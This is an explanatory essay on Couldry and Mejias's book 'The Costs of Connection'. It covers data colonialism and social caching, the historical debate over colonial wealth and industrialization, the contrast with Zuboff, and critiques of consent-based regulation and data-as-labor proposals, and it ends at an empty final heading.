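# "The Costs of Connection" by Nick Couldry and Ulises A. Mejias

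## What the book says about how data is taken from daily life

Stanford University Press published *The Costs of Connection*, a work of social theory by Nick Couldry and Ulises A. Mejias, in August 2019. The book is about the data that companies collect from ordinary activities, such as chatting with friends, driving or shopping, and turn into profit. Couldry and Mejias argue that this collection is a new stage of colonialism, which they call data colonialism. They define it as an emerging order that appropriates human life so that companies can continuously extract data from it for profit. They mean "colonialism" literally, which critics have contested.

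Couldry is a sociologist of media. When the book appeared, he was Professor of Media, Communications and Social Theory at the London School of Economics. His earlier work dealt largely with the power of media institutions to shape what people take to be real. Mejias teaches communication studies at the State University of New York at Oswego and writes on the philosophy of technology and the political economy of digital media. One grew up in London and the other in Mexico.

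The book has three parts. "Extracting" explains how companies obtain data and compares the process with the colonial past. "Ordering" covers how this affects personal autonomy and knowledge of society. In "Reconnecting", Couldry and Mejias look for alternatives. They give "Extracting" more than half of the text and "Reconnecting" about thirty pages, so the book mainly describes the problem.

### Colonialism, coloniality and decolonial thought

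Couldry and Mejias date colonialism from the arrival of Europeans in the Americas and distinguish it from older kinds of empire. In their chapter summaries, they give it four features: the appropriation of resources, unequal social relations, unequal distribution of the economic benefits, and ideologies that tried to justify the other three. They find all four in the data economy, where the ideal of "connection" serves as the justification.

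Coloniality is the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano's term for the hierarchies of power and knowledge that colonialism created and that outlast colonial rule. A former colony may have governed itself for two centuries and still trade, teach and rank people in ways its colonizers established. Decolonial thinkers look beyond colonial government and reject the claim that Western ways of knowing and organizing life are universal.

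Couldry and Mejias argue that data colonialism is literally colonialism because data extraction serves the same function as historical colonialism, acquiring resources on a vast scale and making the dispossession seem natural. They do not claim that its contents or violence match those of historical colonialism, and they say explicitly that it is not a new slavery.

### How extraction works

Couldry and Mejias use the word "data" more narrowly than most people do. In the preface, they define it as information that passes from human life to infrastructures that collect and process it, and they make profit part of the concept. A shopping list counts as data if it is stored in Google's note-taking app Keep, but not if it is written on paper. The clearest case is an algorithm that compares the lists of all Keep's users. A census from which no company profits would not count. Because the definition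 includes profit, Couldry and Mejias cannot present the link between data and profit as a discovery. How much of everyday life yields data of this kind is still an open factual question.

The book's most everyday example is WaterMinder, an app that reminds people to drink water. The Irish novelist Sally Rooney had a series of fainting spells, her doctors told her to drink more, and she ended up relying on the app to remind her. It sets a quota, tracks users' progress and awards "achievements" they can share with friends.

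Drinking has to become trackable before anyone can extract data from it, because thirst leaves no record by itself. The designers of an app that tracks drinking must divide the habit into countable units, set a target and give people a reason to log each glass. Couldry and Mejias describe this as configuring human life so that it seems to generate data naturally. They dislike the slogan that data is the new oil because it hides this work. Oil lies in the ground whether or not anyone drills for it, but data, as Couldry and Mejias (2019) point out in *Making data colonialism liveable*, exists only after somebody has rearranged life to produce it.

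A WaterMinder user who logs every glass for months, rather than just one, has entered what Couldry and Mejias call a data relation. Data relations are relations between people and institutions, not between pieces of data. They are formed through digital tools and make data available for extraction. The user may feel that she is dealing with her own health, or with friends who see her achievements, but she also has an ongoing arrangement with the app's maker. In a passage that the media researcher Vincent Obia (2022) quotes in his review, Couldry and Mejias write that data relations make extraction seem "both valid and beyond challenge".

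WaterMinder relies on convenience and a little competition, but other data relations rely on money or authority. A passage from chapter 4 that a reader copied out on Douban, a Chinese book site, describes Snapshot, a program from the US car insurer Progressive that sets premiums by monitoring how a customer drives, using criteria that vary by state. In *Today's colonial data grab is deepening global inequalities*, Couldry and Mejias (2024) give two more examples, a worker whose employer scores every movement and a child whose every mistake stays on record with an educational platform, neither of whom could easily delete the software.

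The next operation is storage. A record of one glass of water at three in the afternoon is worth nothing to a company until it can compare it with records from other people and other moments. Couldry and Mejias use the term social caching for capturing personal data and storing it for later profitable use, even if that use is not yet known. Because larger data sets allow finer comparisons, collectors have no reason to stop. Chapter 4 cites an employee of the Los Angeles Police Department who described the practice there as collecting ever more data in the hope that "something good will just happen". For WaterMinder, caching would mean keeping all users' logs and matching them with, say, age, location or purchases until the company could sort people into types, which it could do without Rooney's name. Companies often act on what scholars call a data double, a statistical profile that is tied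 to a real person and may be used to judge her.

Firms can then make money by targeting advertising or selling the data on. In a 2024 interview with Anna D'Alton of the *LSE Review of Books*, Couldry and Mejias added that much data is worth more to a company that keeps it for internal use. They also said that platforms sell people's lives back to them as services that organize or predict, and that even unused data can raise a firm's stock market value.

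The WaterMinder example shows well how software turns a habit into a record. Couldry and Mejias observe that the infrastructure behind the app offers somebody a profit, but they present no evidence of whether its maker sells, analyses or deletes the logs. Their 2024 article includes a woman who learns that a fitness app is selling her information to third parties, but she too is an unnamed example.

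*Data Grab* (Mejias and Couldry, 2024), the pair's second book on the subject, gives firmer evidence. It describes Lasso, a US health marketing company. On its website, Lasso advertises a product that lets marketers assemble audiences using diagnosis, medication, procedure and insurance data, and refresh them every week. Lasso states that it complies with US health data rules. An advertiser can reach people with a particular medical history without ever seeing their names, which is roughly what the theory predicts for a habit like Rooney's.

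### The social quantification sector

Couldry and Mejias call the industries that build and run this infrastructure the social quantification sector. Across the preface and their 2019 article, they name the following members.

| Group | Firms named |
|---|---|
| Makers of connected devices | Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Samsung, and less familiar makers of "smart" fridges, heating systems and cars |
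| Builders of platforms and online tools | Alibaba, Baidu, Facebook, Google, Tencent, WeChat |
| Data brokers and processors | Acxiom, Equifax, TalkingData |
| Organizations that depend on social data for their basic functions | Netflix and Spotify, which customize services; Airbnb, Uber and Didi, which link sellers and buyers; Palantir and Axon, which work in government or security |

Businesses outside the sector analyse their own internal data and rely on the sector for advertising and marketing. Couldry and Mejias call the larger business order that includes both the Cloud Empire. In it, data extraction has spread to every area of life and come to seem natural.

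The category is broad enough to include Samsung, Equifax and Netflix, but it doesn't include every company that uses data. A bakery chain that advertises on Facebook is a customer of the sector, not a member, because it would still sell bread if the data stopped, whereas Facebook's advertising business would not survive. The category also includes data brokers, which discussions of "Big Tech" tend to leave out, and Obia considers this an advantage.

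The sector's boundary is much less clear for companies that depend only partly on social data. Netflix would still have its films without data, though it would lose its recommendations. Uber needs location data to match riders with drivers, but it earns its money from rides. Couldry and Mejias do not say how much a company must depend on data to belong to the sector. Their lists also vary, with Palantir grouped with data brokers in the preface and with Axon, formerly Taser, in the article. In the later *Data Grab*, the sector is one part of a chapter on "the new colonial class", which also includes the "algorithmic state" and even consumers. The concept is useful enough for mapping who supplies whom, but an economist would have to define its boundary before using it to measure how much profit comes from data.

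### Logistics and the two centres of power

Couldry and Mejias begin their history of data extraction with logistics, the coordination of production and transport along global supply chains. In the late twentieth century, companies spread their production across many countries and needed continuous flows of data to keep track of it. Relational databases, which let a business find patterns in records from many different sources, made this possible decades before social media. From the 1980s, marketers also built up credit card and other consumer data. The Internet of Things, meaning everyday objects with network connections, then extended tracking from the sale of a product to its use. The preface cites IBM's forecast that such devices would "liquify whole industries", much as financial markets make securities easy to trade.

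Couldry and Mejias believe that continuous data collection has become the ordinary way to run a business, rather than a practice that began with a few social media companies and might end if they were reformed. In this they differ from Shoshana Zuboff, whose term "surveillance capitalism" refers to a business model that profits from using personal data to predict and shape behaviour.

Logistics supports this claim only up to a point. It shows that the method is older than social media and was used by companies that nobody thinks of as platforms. But a supply chain system mostly tracks containers, parts and pallets, while the book's definition of data concerns information from human life. Logistics data fits that definition when it covers warehouse staff and drivers, since a system that tracks a parcel can also time the person who carries it. The tracked workers the book describes belong in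 this account, and arguably deserve more space in it than social media users do.

Couldry and Mejias argue that data colonialism, unlike historical colonialism with its centres in Europe, has at least two poles, the United States and China, and that India may later become another. It also extracts data from populations at home as well as abroad, including citizens of former colonial powers. For China, they point to companies (Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Didi) and to state policy. The "Internet Plus" policy of 2015 called for integrating the internet into every area of the economy, with special emphasis on efficient logistics, and a later plan for artificial intelligence also proposed "smart logistics". Policy papers are better evidence of intentions than of results, but the companies' size makes the case for a second pole hard to dismiss. Obia reads the book as treating China's joint surveillance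 by state and business as the most advanced form of the Cloud Empire.

### What changes in Marx's account

Karl Marx explained capitalism through labour relations, in which workers sell their capacity to work and employers profit from it. Couldry and Mejias add data relations to this account. In *Making data colonialism liveable* they predict that data relations will become as natural to people as labour relations, and will form a second pillar of the social order on which capitalism rests. The preface states that capitalism extends its reach to new human activities while still exploiting labour, and Couldry (2020), in a later chapter, again pairs data relations with labour relations. These texts do not support the suggestion in Obia's review that data relations have replaced labour relations in the theory.

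Couldry and Mejias choose not to extend the idea of labour to cover data, though they acknowledge that Marx himself sometimes used the word for nearly all life activity. Their reason is that people who chat online or look at a friend's pictures do not think of themselves as producing anything. Calling it work would also hide what is new, which is that a company can profit from someone who is resting. A person in this role is more like a raw material than a worker. The preface uses Marx's examples of seed and manure, which were once part of a farming household's own cycle with the land and later became inputs that capital controlled.

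### Private knowledge of society

Social caching also gives its owners knowledge about society. In chapter 4, "The Hollowing Out of the Social", Couldry and Mejias argue that this corporate knowledge is overriding older public knowledge of social life, much of it paid for by public investment. Under industrial capitalism, that older knowledge helped societies compensate for some of the horrors of the factory age. Companies gather their knowledge less openly, answer to neither citizens nor governments for it, and use it to draw hidden, profitable distinctions between people. Couldry and Mejias call the result "social capture", in which whatever lets a company or a state adjust other people's behaviour in its own interest counts as knowledge. They also blame social scientists, who they think have been too taken with big data to object.

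The maker of a popular hydration app could learn more about when people drink than any health ministry learns from its surveys, and would have no duty to publish it. Chapter 4 also mentions researchers at the University of Michigan and Northeastern University who went to court over a US computer crime law, because the government's reading of it would have stopped them from testing whether platforms treat people fairly. Such evidence makes a good case that private knowledge of society is growing and that outsiders struggle to check it. The stronger claim that corporate data is replacing the work of national statistics offices, which still run censuses and surveys, would need evidence that public bodies are collecting less or that decisions once based on public figures now rest on private ones. Couldry and Mejias do allow that civic and public institutions may use social data responsibly and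 modestly.

### Generative AI

*The Costs of Connection* (2019) treats artificial intelligence chiefly as a means of processing data. Mejias and Couldry gave AI a larger role in *Data Grab*, which they finished in June 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Until recently, they write, the main worry was that companies used the data they gathered for surveillance, marketing and profiling. With generative AI, companies also use collective culture as raw material for machines that can do the work of the people who made it. Google trained MusicLM, which composes from written instructions, on 280,000 hours of music, and Mejias and Couldry doubt that it licensed all of it. In July 2023 Google revised its privacy policy to reserve the right to train AI models on publicly available information.

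The concept of social caching fits the training of AI on stored data well. People posted photographs and comments for years before anyone planned to train a chatbot on them, and companies found this profitable use for the stored material later. Data, unlike land, is also what economists call a nonrival good, so a company can exploit the same data set for advertising and for training without using it up. The concept of data relations fits less well, because AI can also draw on writers who never agreed to any terms of service, such as Jane Austen, whose style Couldry and Mejias say it can imitate. Training on published books looks more like copying finished works than tracking daily life, and the 2019 theory had no separate concept for that.

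Couldry and Mejias argue that copyright is too narrow a frame for understanding how data is taken. In their 2024 Truthout article, *AI Companies Want to Colonize Our Data. Here's How We Stop Them*, they note that novelists and newspapers can sue, while nobody brings prominent cases over the emails, photos and videos that ordinary people upload. They compare the treatment of this material with *terra nullius*, "no one's land", the legal fiction under which Britain claimed Australia. A 2025 article by João Magalhães and Couldry, listed in LSE's catalogue, applies the same phrase to the technologies on which Facebook was built.

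Couldry and Mejias have since used their terms more loosely. In a December 2024 passage reproduced in Berkman Klein Center's *The elite contradictions of generative AI* (2024), Couldry wrote of letting technological progress "colonize our future", which is almost certainly a metaphor. In February 2025 both authors applied the term data colonialism to the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting office in the US government. The office's aim, according to the extract in Berkman Klein Center's *Data Colonialism Comes Home To The US* (2025), was "not merely to make money by tracking what users do". That may well be true of the office, but it fits poorly with a definition of data that includes profit.

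Couldry's recent work has moved from data towards thought. In July 2025, Couldry (2025) used the framework of data colonialism in *When the hypernudge becomes the rule in platform advertising* to examine Mark Zuckerberg's claim that Meta's AI could replace advertising agencies. At a conference in Bremen that year, according to notes on snurb.info, he described three changes over two decades: business and government turned everyday life into data, social media used that data to capture attention and steer behaviour, and corporations are now capturing the human mind itself through AI. He develops this last idea in *Predatory AI* (Couldry, 2026), which Polity scheduled for 26 November 2026. In it he warns against trading away human cognitive resources to corporations, and traces the damage through work, education and the arts.

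## The claim that colonialism prepared the way for capitalism

Couldry and Mejias compare data extraction with colonialism partly because of what they expect to follow from it. Their historical argument has three steps.

1. From about 1500, European powers seized land, resources and labour overseas. The wealth they gained and the methods they developed made industrial capitalism possible.
2. Data extraction has the same function as those seizures, which is to acquire resources on a vast scale and turn them into profit.
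3. Data extraction may therefore prepare a new stage of capitalism, which Couldry and Mejias consider "too new to reliably name".

Industrial capitalism here means the factory-based, wage-labour economy that arose in Britain from the late eighteenth century. Couldry and Mejias write in the preface that capital was already expanding in the sixteenth century, as Spain, Portugal and Britain built their empires, so they do not claim that colonialism came before capital itself.

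Couldry and Mejias also state the claim in a weaker and a stronger form. In the preface, they write that colonial profits "helped create the preconditions" for industrial capitalism. In *Making data colonialism liveable*, they write that industrial capitalism "was only made possible by" the profits and social changes that colonialism brought. The second claim is stronger because it implies that Britain could not have industrialized without colonialism. Historians have produced good evidence for the weaker claim but much less for the stronger one.

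### Does the analogy hold today?

Historical colonialism began long before factories existed, and its connection with industrial capitalism became clear only after centuries. Data colonialism, by contrast, arises inside a mature capitalist economy. Couldry and Mejias say that capitalism drives it, so it is odd to present it as a preparation for capitalism.

A looser version of the analogy still holds. If capital was already behind the conquests of the sixteenth century, then in both periods an existing kind of capitalism seized a new resource and turned into another kind. But one could also describe that pattern as capitalism repeatedly expanding, in which case the word "colonialism" adds less. Couldry and Mejias (2021), in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, discuss a rival account of this sort, the geographer David Harvey's "accumulation by dispossession", in which capitalism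 grows by taking things from people. They grant that capitalism depends on landgrabs, but object that Harvey keeps capitalism as the main explanation when the most obvious historical reference point for a landgrab is colonial. This is a good reason to make the comparison, but it does not settle whether capitalism or colonialism is the main explanation.

The forecast of a new stage of capitalism also rests on a single precedent, the colonialism that emerged around 1500. Couldry and Mejias say themselves that there is no other precedent for such a shift in the resources open to exploitation, and one case cannot establish that vast new resources regularly produce new stages of capitalism. A forecast about a stage that has no name is also hard to test. The preface describes the stage in part, as a capitalism that exploits data and uses human life as a direct input to production. By that description,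 it has arguably begun and is hard to distinguish from data colonialism.

### The case for continuity

Each of the four features that Couldry and Mejias find in historical colonialism has a present counterpart. Data from human life replaces land and minerals as the appropriated resource. The unequal relation is now between corporations that own the infrastructure and people who need it to have a social life. As an example of unequal gains, Mejias and Couldry cite Apple in *Data Grab*, which was worth more on the stock market than the combined listed companies of any country except the United States and Japan. The justifying ideologies include the ideal of connection and the belief that every part of life has to become data.

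These four features fit, but they also fit a medieval manor, where a lord took part of what his peasants grew, ruled over them, kept most of the gain and had a church to justify it. Scale distinguishes colonialism from such cases better. European colonizers acquired about 83,000 square miles a year between 1800 and 1875 and about 240,000 a year from then until 1914. Mejias and Couldry add that one person in three lived under colonial rule as late as 1945, and that about one in three now has a Facebook account. Facebook's reach is similar, but its users can close their accounts, and colonial subjects had no comparable way out.

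People also get useful services in return for their data. *Data Grab* answers this point well with the example of the electrical grid that the British built in the Madras Presidency in India in the early twentieth century. The grid powered hospitals, trams and cinemas, but also weapons factories, the lighthouses that guided colonial cargo and the electric fences around prisons. So a technology can benefit the people it helps to control, and an app's usefulness does not prove that the arrangement behind it is either fair or unfair.

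*Data Grab* also compares the *Requerimiento* of 1513 with early terms of service for Google's Chrome browser. The *Requerimiento* was a demand for submission that Spanish conquistadors read out, in Spanish, to people who did not speak it. The Chrome terms gave Google a perpetual and irrevocable licence to any content users submitted. Mejias and Couldry say that Google will not enslave anyone, but they argue that in both cases people "agreed" to terms they had no real chance of understanding. This parallel works better than most because it is about a specific trick and not about colonialism as a whole.

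### The four X's

Chapter 3 of *The Costs of Connection* organizes the comparison under the verbs explore, expand, exploit and exterminate. Players of strategy video games know them as the "four X's", and *Data Grab* introduces them through the 1994 game *Sid Meier's Colonization*. The examples below come from the two books.

| | Historical colonialism | Data colonialism |
|---|---|---|
| Explore | Missions to "discover" places that Europeans could control | Tracking of new areas of life, such as homes, workouts and commutes |
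| Expand | The British South Africa Company's wars in what is now Zimbabwe, where European migrants, 5% of the population, held about half the land by 1930 | Facebook's provision of internet infrastructure in more than thirty African countries |
| Exploit | Caribbean sugar from slave plantations, about 5% of British GDP at its eighteenth-century peak | Use of personal records for targeted advertising and profiling |
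| Exterminate | The mass death of indigenous peoples in the Americas | The gradual loss of social spaces outside data relations |

Exploring and expanding are hard to tell apart today, and Couldry and Mejias discuss them together as the capture of "virtual territories". "Explore" is also an awkward word to use for a resource that companies have to create by rearranging people's habits, though Couldry and Mejias note that colonizers also had to rework nature before they could profit from it.

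Exploitation is the closest match between the two systems, since both turn what they take into wealth for somebody else. But the losses differ, because the Ndebele could no longer use land that settlers held, while a woman whose phone records her walks can still go walking. Couldry and Mejias say her loss is that an external power has invaded the space of the self. That may be right, but it depends on a philosophical argument about selfhood that the history of colonialism cannot provide.

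"Exterminate" is the weakest of the four. In *Data Grab*, Mejias and Couldry concede that the picture is "more complex". They say colonialism caused the deaths of 175 million indigenous people in the Americas, 100 million people in India and 36 million Africans "in transit" during the slave trade. But *Slavery and the British Industrial Revolution* (Heblich, Redding and Voth, 2023) cites an estimate that slave ships took on 10.6 million people in all, so the figure of 36 million could be right only if it includes a very large number who died before boarding.

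Data extraction has caused nothing comparable, so Couldry and Mejias redefine "extermination" in the data economy as "the gradual elimination of social spaces that can exist outside data relations". They reason that genocide always destroyed languages and ways of life along with people, and that data colonialism continues this cultural destruction. But "extermination" doesn't ordinarily mean cultural destruction alone. They also say that data colonialism continues a homogenizing project of the mass media, and by that reasoning television would seem to be a form of extermination too.

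Their second book has better material for this comparison. British manufacturers flooded India with cheap machine-made cloth and destroyed the livelihoods of its spinners and weavers. In 1763 the British government told the governor of Quebec not to approve any law setting up manufactures that would hurt Britain. Mejias and Couldry call this economic extermination and compare it with Big Tech's anti-competitive practices. "Eliminating alternatives" would describe both without suggesting mass death.

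Couldry and Mejias generally answer mismatches of this kind by saying that they compare colonialism's function, not its form. This rule is reasonable up to a point, because colonialism took many forms, and a sugar island had little in common with a trading post. But if every difference is one of form, no difference can count against the comparison. The four X's also fit this rule poorly, because they mostly describe methods, and Couldry and Mejias say in their 2021 article that particular methods are not the core of colonialism. Their argument would lose little without the four X's.

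### The historians behind the argument

For the claim about wealth, Couldry and Mejias draw on Eric Williams, the Trinidadian historian who published *Capitalism and Slavery* in 1944. Williams studied the triangular trade, in which British ships took manufactured goods to Africa, enslaved people to the Americas and plantation crops home. He called the profits from this trade and from direct colonial trade "one of the main streams" of the capital that financed the Industrial Revolution.

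Couldry and Mejias quote Sven Beckert, a historian of cotton, who places slavery, colonialism and forced labour at the "very core" of capitalism's history. Their main source on methods is Edward Baptist, a historian of American slavery. He describes how a man with credit, cotton and a long list of slaves could make things happen across the trading world as if by pushing a button. Couldry and Mejias argue that treating people as property encouraged owners to keep precise accounts and maximize profit, habits we now associate with modern business. On this view, the plantation was a forerunner of data processing as well as of the factory.

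Couldry and Mejias use these historians to challenge a common reading of Marx. "Primitive accumulation" is Marx's term for the violent seizures that made capitalism possible by concentrating wealth in a few hands and leaving other people with only their labour to sell. Couldry and Mejias object to Marxists who treat plantation slavery as part of this early stage and assume that industrial capitalism then left it behind. Plantations and factories existed side by side for a long time, and the factories spun cotton grown on the plantations. Marx himself was less dismissive of slavery's role than some of his followers. In a line that Heblich and colleagues quote, he wrote that wage labour in Europe needed slavery in the New World as its "pedestal".

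Baptist's work is the most disputed of the three. He argued that enslaved people picked more cotton per day over time because planters tortured them more systematically. The economic historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode attribute much of the increase to better varieties of cotton plant, and they say that Baptist greatly overstated cotton's share of the American economy by counting some output more than once. These criticisms make Baptist a poor authority for the claim that slavery's methods explain the growth of industry, but they don't affect the evidence about plantation bookkeeping.

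### How much did colonialism contribute?

In *European Economic Development* (1982), Patrick O'Brien made the best-known sceptical estimate of how much trade with the "periphery", roughly the colonies and other regions that supplied Europe, added to output and investment in Europe's leading economies. He concluded that "the periphery was peripheral". According to a reader's notes on the article, which a blogger posted as *european economic development* (2011), this trade came to about 1% of national product in the late 1700s and supplied about 15% of gross investment in Britain between 1760 and 1850. O'Brien also argued, according to the same notes, that competition kept profits ordinary and that the trade peaked only when Britain was already gaining its advantage.

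Fifteen percent is enough to justify the phrase "one of the main streams", but too little to show that Britain could not have industrialized without the colonies.

Historians also disagree about what to count. Heblich and colleagues report that conventional estimates put the profits of slave trading at around 0.5% of British GDP. The economic historian Barbara Solow added the profits of owning slaves and arrived at about 5%, which equalled roughly 80% of all domestic investment. Planters could spend their profits on other things, so this does not mean that they paid for 80% of Britain's investment. Other scholars have calculated that Britain made no profit from the plantations.

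Heblich and colleagues tried to overcome this problem by comparing places within Britain. When Parliament abolished slavery in 1833, it compensated the slaveholders, and the records show how much slave wealth individuals held. But slaveholders may have come from places that would have prospered anyway, so the three economists used the weather to address this. When bad weather lengthened an Atlantic crossing, water ran out, disease spread and more captives died. Traders lost money on those voyages and were less likely to stay in the business. The economists traced slave traders to their ancestral homes and found that places held more slave wealth in 1833 if fewer captives had died on their traders' voyages.

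Those places had also industrialized more. An increase of one standard deviation (the typical spread between places) in slaveholder wealth raised manufacturing employment by 0.90 standard deviations and lowered agricultural employment by 0.75. The economists found no significant differences between these places and others before Britain entered the slave trade. This is much stronger evidence than a list of mill owners who also owned slaves, though such people existed. For example, eight of the fifteen founders of the company that built the Great Western Cotton Works in Bristol appear in the compensation records.

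Heblich and colleagues estimated the effect on the whole country using a model in which slave owners invest part of their slave wealth at home, mostly nearby. They found that by 1833 slavery had raised national income by 3.5%, equivalent to about a decade of growth, and income in the places most involved by more than 40%. Capitalists' total income rose by 11%, while landowners' fell slightly.

On these figures, Britain without slave wealth would have been about ten years behind but still industrializing. This result supports Williams and the cautious wording in the preface, and it counts against the stronger claim, "only made possible by". It does not fully test that claim, because it covers only wealth from British involvement in slavery. It leaves out what Britain gained from ruling India and from the cotton that enslaved people grew in the United States, which is central to Beckert's case.

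A different objection draws on the Marxist historians Robert Brenner and Ellen Meiksins Wood, who place the origin of capitalism in the English countryside. Tenant farmers there had to compete for leases, and dispossessed peasants had to work for wages. If they are right, the decisive change happened in England before colonial profits could have paid for it. O'Brien, in *Was the British Industrial Revolution a Conjuncture in Global Economic History?*, also gives English farming a large role. Landowners enclosed land into bigger farms, which fed the towns and released workers for industry. But he also credits coal, technology and a navy that protected foreign trade, and he thinks it is futile to separate British from foreign ingredients in the goods Britain made.

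O'Brien doesn't think that English farming changed peacefully through the market, either. He describes "internal colonization", including the violent expropriation of church and common land by a small elite. This history may be a better precedent for data extraction than overseas conquest is. Companies that track people in their own country resemble landlords who fenced off a common at least as much as they resemble conquistadors. Couldry and Mejias could accept the comparison, but it would weaken their claim that colonialism is the only precedent.

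### What the long view changes: the contrast with Zuboff

Shoshana Zuboff treats the same companies as something new. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), she calls their business model a "rogue mutation of capitalism" and traces it to the early 2000s, when Google, under pressure from investors after the dot-com crash, began using records of people's behaviour to target advertising. She has a serious reason for seeing a break with industrial capitalism, whose firms needed the public as workers and customers and so had some stake in how ordinary people lived. A company that sells other businesses predictions about its users depends on those users much less.

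Couldry and Mejias read Zuboff as saying that reformers can rein in surveillance capitalism and return capitalism to an "unproblematic path". This is a little unfair, since she compares the threat to human nature with the damage that industrial capitalism did to the natural world. Couldry and Mejias acknowledge that she also draws parallels with colonial conquest, but think she uses colonial history only for a "striking echo" and never explains what is colonial about data.

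Viewed over five hundred years, taking new resources looks like capitalism's normal practice, which reforming a few companies would not end. The long view also includes people outside the United States and Europe, whereas Couldry and Mejias say Zuboff mainly addresses American and European citizens. It also draws attention to people's subjection to an outside power and to the belief in a single superior form of knowledge, both of which might otherwise seem like side effects. Couldry and Mejias find that belief both in European claims to reason and in the promises of Big Data.

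Zuboff's account explains the timing better. A five-century-old drive cannot explain why companies began tracking online behaviour around 2000, so Couldry and Mejias have to add the computer networks of the past thirty years, while Zuboff can point to specific decisions at one firm. The two accounts differ most over what would happen if governments banned advertising that relies on personal data. Zuboff's implies that the ban would remove much of the incentive for tracking, while Couldry and Mejias's implies that employers, insurers and logistics companies would carry on collecting data much as before. The long history of data collection in logistics and consumer credit supports Couldry and Mejias here, though ordinary competition to cut costs and risks would explain that history just as well as colonialism does.

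## Why the authors want more than regulation, and what they propose

Couldry and Mejias would still object to data collection by employers, insurers and app makers even if governments banned advertising that relies on personal data. They think continuous tracking harms people whatever anyone later does with the data, because it violates the minimal integrity of the self, the bounded space a person needs to be a self at all. The harm happens when companies collect data, so rules about how they use the data cannot repair it.

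### The harm of being tracked

Couldry and Mejias take this idea from two philosophers. One of them, G. W. F. Hegel, defined freedom as "the freedom to be with oneself in the other", meaning that people become free through their relations with others. Couldry and Mejias (2019) stressed the words "to be with oneself" in *Colonized by Data*, a talk about the book at Harvard. A person who asks whether she loves someone or is happy with her life needs to know that no external system stands between her and the thought.

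Hegel also helped to justify colonialism, so Couldry and Mejias turned to a second source, Enrique Dussel, an Argentine-Mexican philosopher who wrote *Philosophy of Liberation* as a challenge to Western thought. Dussel wrote of the "natural substantivity of the person", which they explain as a material boundary that each of us knows to be our own and that violence threatens. They believe some such notion underlies every culture's idea of privacy, though two philosophers are a small sample for a claim about all cultures.

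On this view, a company that tracks someone continuously has already intruded on that space by putting an outside system into it, even if no one ever looks at the data. In *Making data colonialism liveable*, Couldry and Mejias call consent "beside the point" because what matters is the monitoring's effect on the self.

The example of a hidden camera in a bedroom supports part of this argument, since most people would feel wronged by it even if nobody ever watched the film. But the victim still has her selfhood, even though she has lost her privacy. To show that tracking threatens selfhood, Couldry and Mejias would need evidence that it makes people less able to reflect or decide. They mention the "chilling" effect of surveillance, but that mainly affects people who know or suspect that someone is watching. Monks, soldiers and hospital patients have long lived under close observation without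 losing their selfhood.

In the Harvard talk, they put the claim more mildly, as a "real possibility" that people will lose hold of the idea of being selves. Psychologists could study that, but the book makes this harder by suggesting, at the start of Chapter 5, that the greatest loss of freedom would be to forget what freedom was. If so, even a person who feels perfectly free might count as evidence of the loss.

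Calzati (2021), in *Decolonising "Data Colonialism"*, objects that the theory's idea of the self is essentialist, meaning it assumes a fixed core and overlooks the historical and material conditions that shape people. Hegel's definition gives this objection some force, because if other people help to form the self, Couldry and Mejias need a way to tell the outside influences that form it from those that invade it. Their test is whether the system is part of the person's own thinking. A tracking app that someone consults every day to decide what to do arguably is.

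The argument also covers different cases from Couldry and Mejias's definition of data, which includes profit. A government that tracked all its citizens at a loss would violate the self as much as a company would. But a heart monitor tracks a patient continuously, and few people would call that a violation. Couldry and Mejias themselves accept a bus app as long as it gathers no other data about its user. They seem to object to tracking that is continuous, hard to escape and for someone else's benefit. Amazon's warehouses are their most convincing example, but one doesn't need a theory of the self to object to an employer who times every movement.

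### Why consent and payment are not enough

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, and Couldry and Mejias say it poses a real challenge to the data industry. Its opening sentence treats the protection of people in the processing of their data as a fundamental right. The law also requires organizations to tell people that their data is being processed, for what purpose, and what any profiling may lead to. Couldry and Mejias argue that before the GDPR, business had largely succeeded in presenting data processing as simply what markets do. They see the law's influence in the change between two United Nations reports on digital privacy. The 2014 report dealt almost entirely with state surveillance, while the 2018 report also covered data collection by corporations.

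Couldry and Mejias object that the GDPR relies on consent and lets data collection continue. Consent is a weak protection because much of the data that affects a person isn't about her. She could refuse every request for her own data and still pay a higher insurance premium because her insurer infers her risk from the records of people like her.

This is a good criticism of consent but only partly fair to the GDPR. Consent is only one of the regulation's six legal grounds for processing personal data. Others include carrying out a contract and an organization's "legitimate interests". The GDPR also requires organizations to collect no more data than they need for a stated purpose. But Couldry and Mejias point out that a business may have a lawful purpose that depends on combining data without limit. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes that would make it easier for companies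 to rely on legitimate interests when they train AI on personal data, so consent may matter even less in future.

The legal scholar Julie Cohen has proposed a stricter principle, "semantic discontinuity", which would restrict combining separate data sets to draw conclusions that people never agreed to. A pharmacy could keep its sales records and a fitness app its running times, but nobody could merge the two to guess who is ill. Couldry and Mejias call the principle important but say it limits only the transfer of data, when "the very act of collecting" is the problem. They may underrate it, because social caching depends on comparing records, so a strict limit on combining them would remove much of the reason to collect data. The limit would do less about a company like Google, which gathers many kinds of data itself.

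Other reformers want companies to pay people for their data. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra, Jaron Lanier, Glen Weyl and two colleagues argued that producing data is work on which AI depends, though companies treat the data as a free by-product of leisure. Payment would recognize that work, encourage people to supply better data and spread the income from AI more widely. They suggested that users organize as workers do in unions, because a few dominant buyers could keep the price near zero. Couldry and Mejias share much of this diagnosis, and also describe the big platforms as near-single buyers of what people produce.

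In an October 2019 article, *Some thoughts on decolonizing data*, Mejias answers such schemes with a thought experiment. Suppose you find that a company has secretly put cameras in your home to record your life for profit, and it offers to pay you instead of removing them. If you were poor, you might accept, but that would not make the arrangement right. He argues that payment puts a "seal of approval" on taking people's data.

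The example is effective against a company that pays for what it has already taken in secret, but less so against a contract that people negotiate in advance, through a union and with a real option to refuse. At the Harvard talk, Primavera De Filippi, who studies blockchain technology and governance, made the more practical objection that a company that pays its users still ends up with the combined data set, which is far more powerful than any one person's share. She suggested borrowing from antitrust law, which can require the owner of an essential facility to let others use it. Couldry and Mejias welcomed collective uses of data but replied that such schemes leave in place an infrastructure that gathers data by default.

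### Taking first and legalizing later

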